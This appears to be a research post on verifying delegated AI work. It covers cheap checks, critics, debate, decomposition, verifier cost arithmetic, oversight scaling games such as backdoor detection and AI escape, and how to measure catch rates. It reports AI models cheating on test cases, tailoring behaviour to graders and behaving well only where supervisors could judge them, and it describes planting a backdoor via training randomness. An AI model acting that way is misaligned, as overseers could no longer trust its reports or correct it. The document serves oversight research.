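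In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth expects people to delegate alignment badly because they don't know what to look for. In the comments, he adds that a single property is enough to block delegation if safety depends on it and people can't easily verify it. A critic answers that Christiano claims only that verification is easier than generation, not that it is easy. Both points can be right. A person might catch 60% of the flaws in safety plans they couldn't have written. Judging the plans would then be much easier than writing them, but the person's judgment would still be too unreliable when one missed flaw could be disastrous.

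### Cheap and reliable checks

When a check is easy and rarely wrong, people can score outcomes and ignore how the generator reached them. Machine-checked proofs are the clearest case. Leike gives a theorem-proving engine as an example of an AI system that would be useful and fairly safe, since a proof checker can reject every invalid proof.

This design depends on the check covering everything that matters. Automatic tests often don't. In a later post, *Alignment is not solved*, Leike recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on test cases. Trying out the answer must also be safe. Running a program is usually the quickest way to judge it, but if the program might contain malicious code, someone has to read it first. Leike thinks rewriting such a program from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

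### Flaws that are hard to find but easy to confirm

If people can confirm a flaw once they see it, critics can search for it. Leike's example is a malicious AI that plants a backdoor, a hidden way to control a model, by manipulating the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who doesn't know this is possible would see nothing wrong in the training code, but a critic who does know can point to the line that sets the random numbers, and the reviewer can check it.

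People then need critics that find most of the flaws and report what they find. Model critiques helped people catch hidden flaws in summaries, but the readers still missed more than half. Critics can also invent flaws, so people must be able to dismiss false alarms. A critic that is a copy of the generator is likely to share the generator's blind spots and may share any incentive to hide flaws.

### Work that splits into checkable steps

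In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a weaker judge. Each attacks the other's claims, and they narrow the dispute until it depends on a point small enough for the judge to check. Decomposition also relies on small checks, but instead of having opponents argue, people or models split the work into parts and check each one.

Debate works only if an honest debater can expose a false claim. Leike discusses a known counterexample in which a dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime. To refute this directly, the honest debater would have to find a divisor, which may be far harder than making the claim. Leike answers that debaters can explain the statistical tests for primality, which the judge can accept as evidence. If a model's answer rests only on an intuition it can't support, the judge should reject the answer, even though it may be right, and people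 may have to use a slower method.

Decomposition requires very accurate checks. If an argument has 20 sound steps and a judge wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps, the judge will reject the whole argument 64% of the time. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

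Zhang and colleagues report that judges in several experiments were more accurate when they heard two debaters than when they heard one model argue for an answer that was wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) extends the comparison to training, where the judge's verdict becomes the reward for a stronger model.

### No gap

Sometimes judging an answer is as hard as producing it. Leike describes an AI that predicts biology well enough to design a drug but can't explain why the drug works. People could run a trial, but a trial wouldn't detect side effects that take decades to appear.

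One option is to supervise the process. Carlsmith compares this with trusting a colleague, whose honest effort is part of the reason to believe work that nobody has fully checked. For AI, the evidence would come from studying how a system behaves where people can judge its work, and from examining its internal workings. This assumes that the system behaves the same way where people can't judge its work. Some o3 checkpoints changed their behaviour according to what they believed the grader wanted, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

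Waiting for outcomes works only if people can reverse the damage and the results arrive in time to be useful. Incentives such as liability worked well in credence-goods experiments, but only because somebody could establish that a repair had failed. An AI system also has no money to lose, so the company that supplies it has to bear the penalty.

If none of these assumptions holds, the remaining option is not to delegate. Leike accepts that people would have to do tasks themselves when the model can't supply evidence. This may matter soon, or may matter already. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) suggests that models have arguably passed the point where reliable human supervision could keep them safe, although developers can still improve alignment.

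### What a check is worth

A check is worth running only if it saves more than it costs. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong and each wrong answer that gets through costs $1,000, so errors cost $50 per answer on average. If a check costs $10, a verifier that catches 80% of the errors saves $40 per answer, while one that catches 20% saves $10 and only breaks even.

False alarms add to the cost. If 95% of answers are right and the verifier rejects 10% of those, it raises a false alarm on 9.5% of all answers. Investigating each one for $50 adds an average of $4.75 per answer.

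| Per answer | Verifier catches 80% of errors | Verifier catches 20% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Losses avoided | $40.00 | $10.00 |
| Cost of the check | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| Cost of false alarms | $4.75 | $4.75 |
| Net saving | $25.25 | −$4.75 |

With these costs, a verifier has to catch at least 29.5% of errors to be worth using. The threshold rises as the generator improves. If 1% of answers are wrong, errors cost an average of $10 per answer, and even a verifier that caught every error and raised no false alarms would only break even.

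When the stakes are high, a check can be worth far more than it costs and still miss too many errors to justify delegating the work. If a wrong answer costs $1 million, the verifier that catches 80% of errors saves an average of $40,000 per answer for a few dollars. But the errors it misses cost an average of $10,000 per answer, so delegating makes sense only if the model's work is worth more than that.

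The calculation also assumes that the catch rate stays the same however much the verifier has to check, which is unlikely if the verifier is a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) studies a guard that decides which of an AI agent's actions to send to a human reviewer who gets tired. For each of the three reviewer capacities it considers, the fewest dangerous actions got through when the guard sent only some of the agent's actions for review.

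To see why, suppose 20 of 400 actions are dangerous. A reviewer who looks at all 400 gets tired and catches 30% of the dangerous ones, or six. If the guard instead sends only the 100 most suspicious actions, ten of which are dangerous, a fresher reviewer who catches 80% of those catches eight.

### When the overseen system pulls ahead

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how oversight degrades as the overseen system gets stronger than its overseer. They had language models play four games, each between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent trying to defeat it. They rated the models with Elo, a chess rating system in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven. They measured general strength with scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and fitted lines showing how skill at each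 game changed with general strength.

The table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the opponent is 400 points stronger in general.

| Game | Overseer's task | Who gained more from general strength | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer among the players | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
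| Backdoor Code | Spot hidden behaviour in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure, but a judge who guesses would be right 50% of the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. At this gap, the judge is estimated to do barely better than guessing.

The estimates cover oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Oversight succeeds only if every stage does. Suppose skill at an oversight game rises point for point with general strength, and an overseer beats an equally strong opponent 90% of the time. It then beats one 400 points stronger 47% of the time. With a model halfway between them, each of the two stages succeeds 74% of the time, so both succeed 55% of the time. Using three equal stages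 lowers this to 53%. If the overseer beats an equal opponent only 30% of the time, oversight across the same 400-point gap succeeds 4% of the time with one stage and 1% with two. Stages therefore help only when the game favours the overseer against an equal opponent.

These figures are rough because they come from fitted lines, and the models misbehaved only because they were instructed to. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers won little more than half of their games against the weakest overseers, so the 10% estimate probably comes from extending the lines beyond the data. Stronger attackers won more because more of their backdoors worked, but they were no better at hiding the ones that did. The game results are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting how often real oversight would fail.

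More recent tests also show weaker judges falling behind. *FormalJudge* (2026) paired judges and agents from the Qwen2.5 family, each with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and measured how often the judges detected deception. Accuracy dropped substantially as the agents grew, and asking the judges to reason first didn't reliably help. Accuracy held up much better when the judge only extracted individual facts and a solver, a program that applies exact logical rules, combined them into a verdict. With this method, a 7B judge was much more accurate on 72B agents than any judge that gave the verdict itself. The solver makes part of the checking easy and reliable, but someone still has to choose the right rules, and the judge has to extract the facts correctly.

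*Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes earlier experiments with a more worrying result. Strong models behaved well where a weak supervisor could judge them and badly where it couldn't, and this deception increased as the ability gap grew. An overseer who measured only the areas they could judge would see no decline in behavior.

### What to measure first

The catch rate is the number in the checking budget that is hardest to estimate and most likely to be overestimated. An overseer should therefore start by measuring the false acceptance rate on the kind of work they plan to delegate, using answers optimised to pass the check. In Wen's programming experiment, people caught about 70% of wrong programs before the model was trained on simple tests and about 52% afterwards. In the budget above, that drop would cut the net saving from $20.45 to $11.30 per answer.

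The overseer needs tasks where the tester has the right answer and the verifier doesn't. For each task, the tester can sample 1,000 answers and keep the wrong one that the verifier scores highest, or train a copy of the generator on the verifier's scores and collect the copy's mistakes. Asking a model for deliberate errors is easier, but those errors are probably easier to catch too. Leike also suggests making small changes that worsen good answers and measuring how often people notice, with and without AI assistance.

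Results from another field are a poor substitute for testing the verifier in its own, since the same models oversaw some games well and others badly. The first test can be small. If the verifier rejects all of 59 independently chosen wrong answers, the overseer can be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 5% of wrong answers optimised to the same degree. A generator that optimises harder may get more wrong answers through, so the overseer should repeat the test whenever the generator improves.
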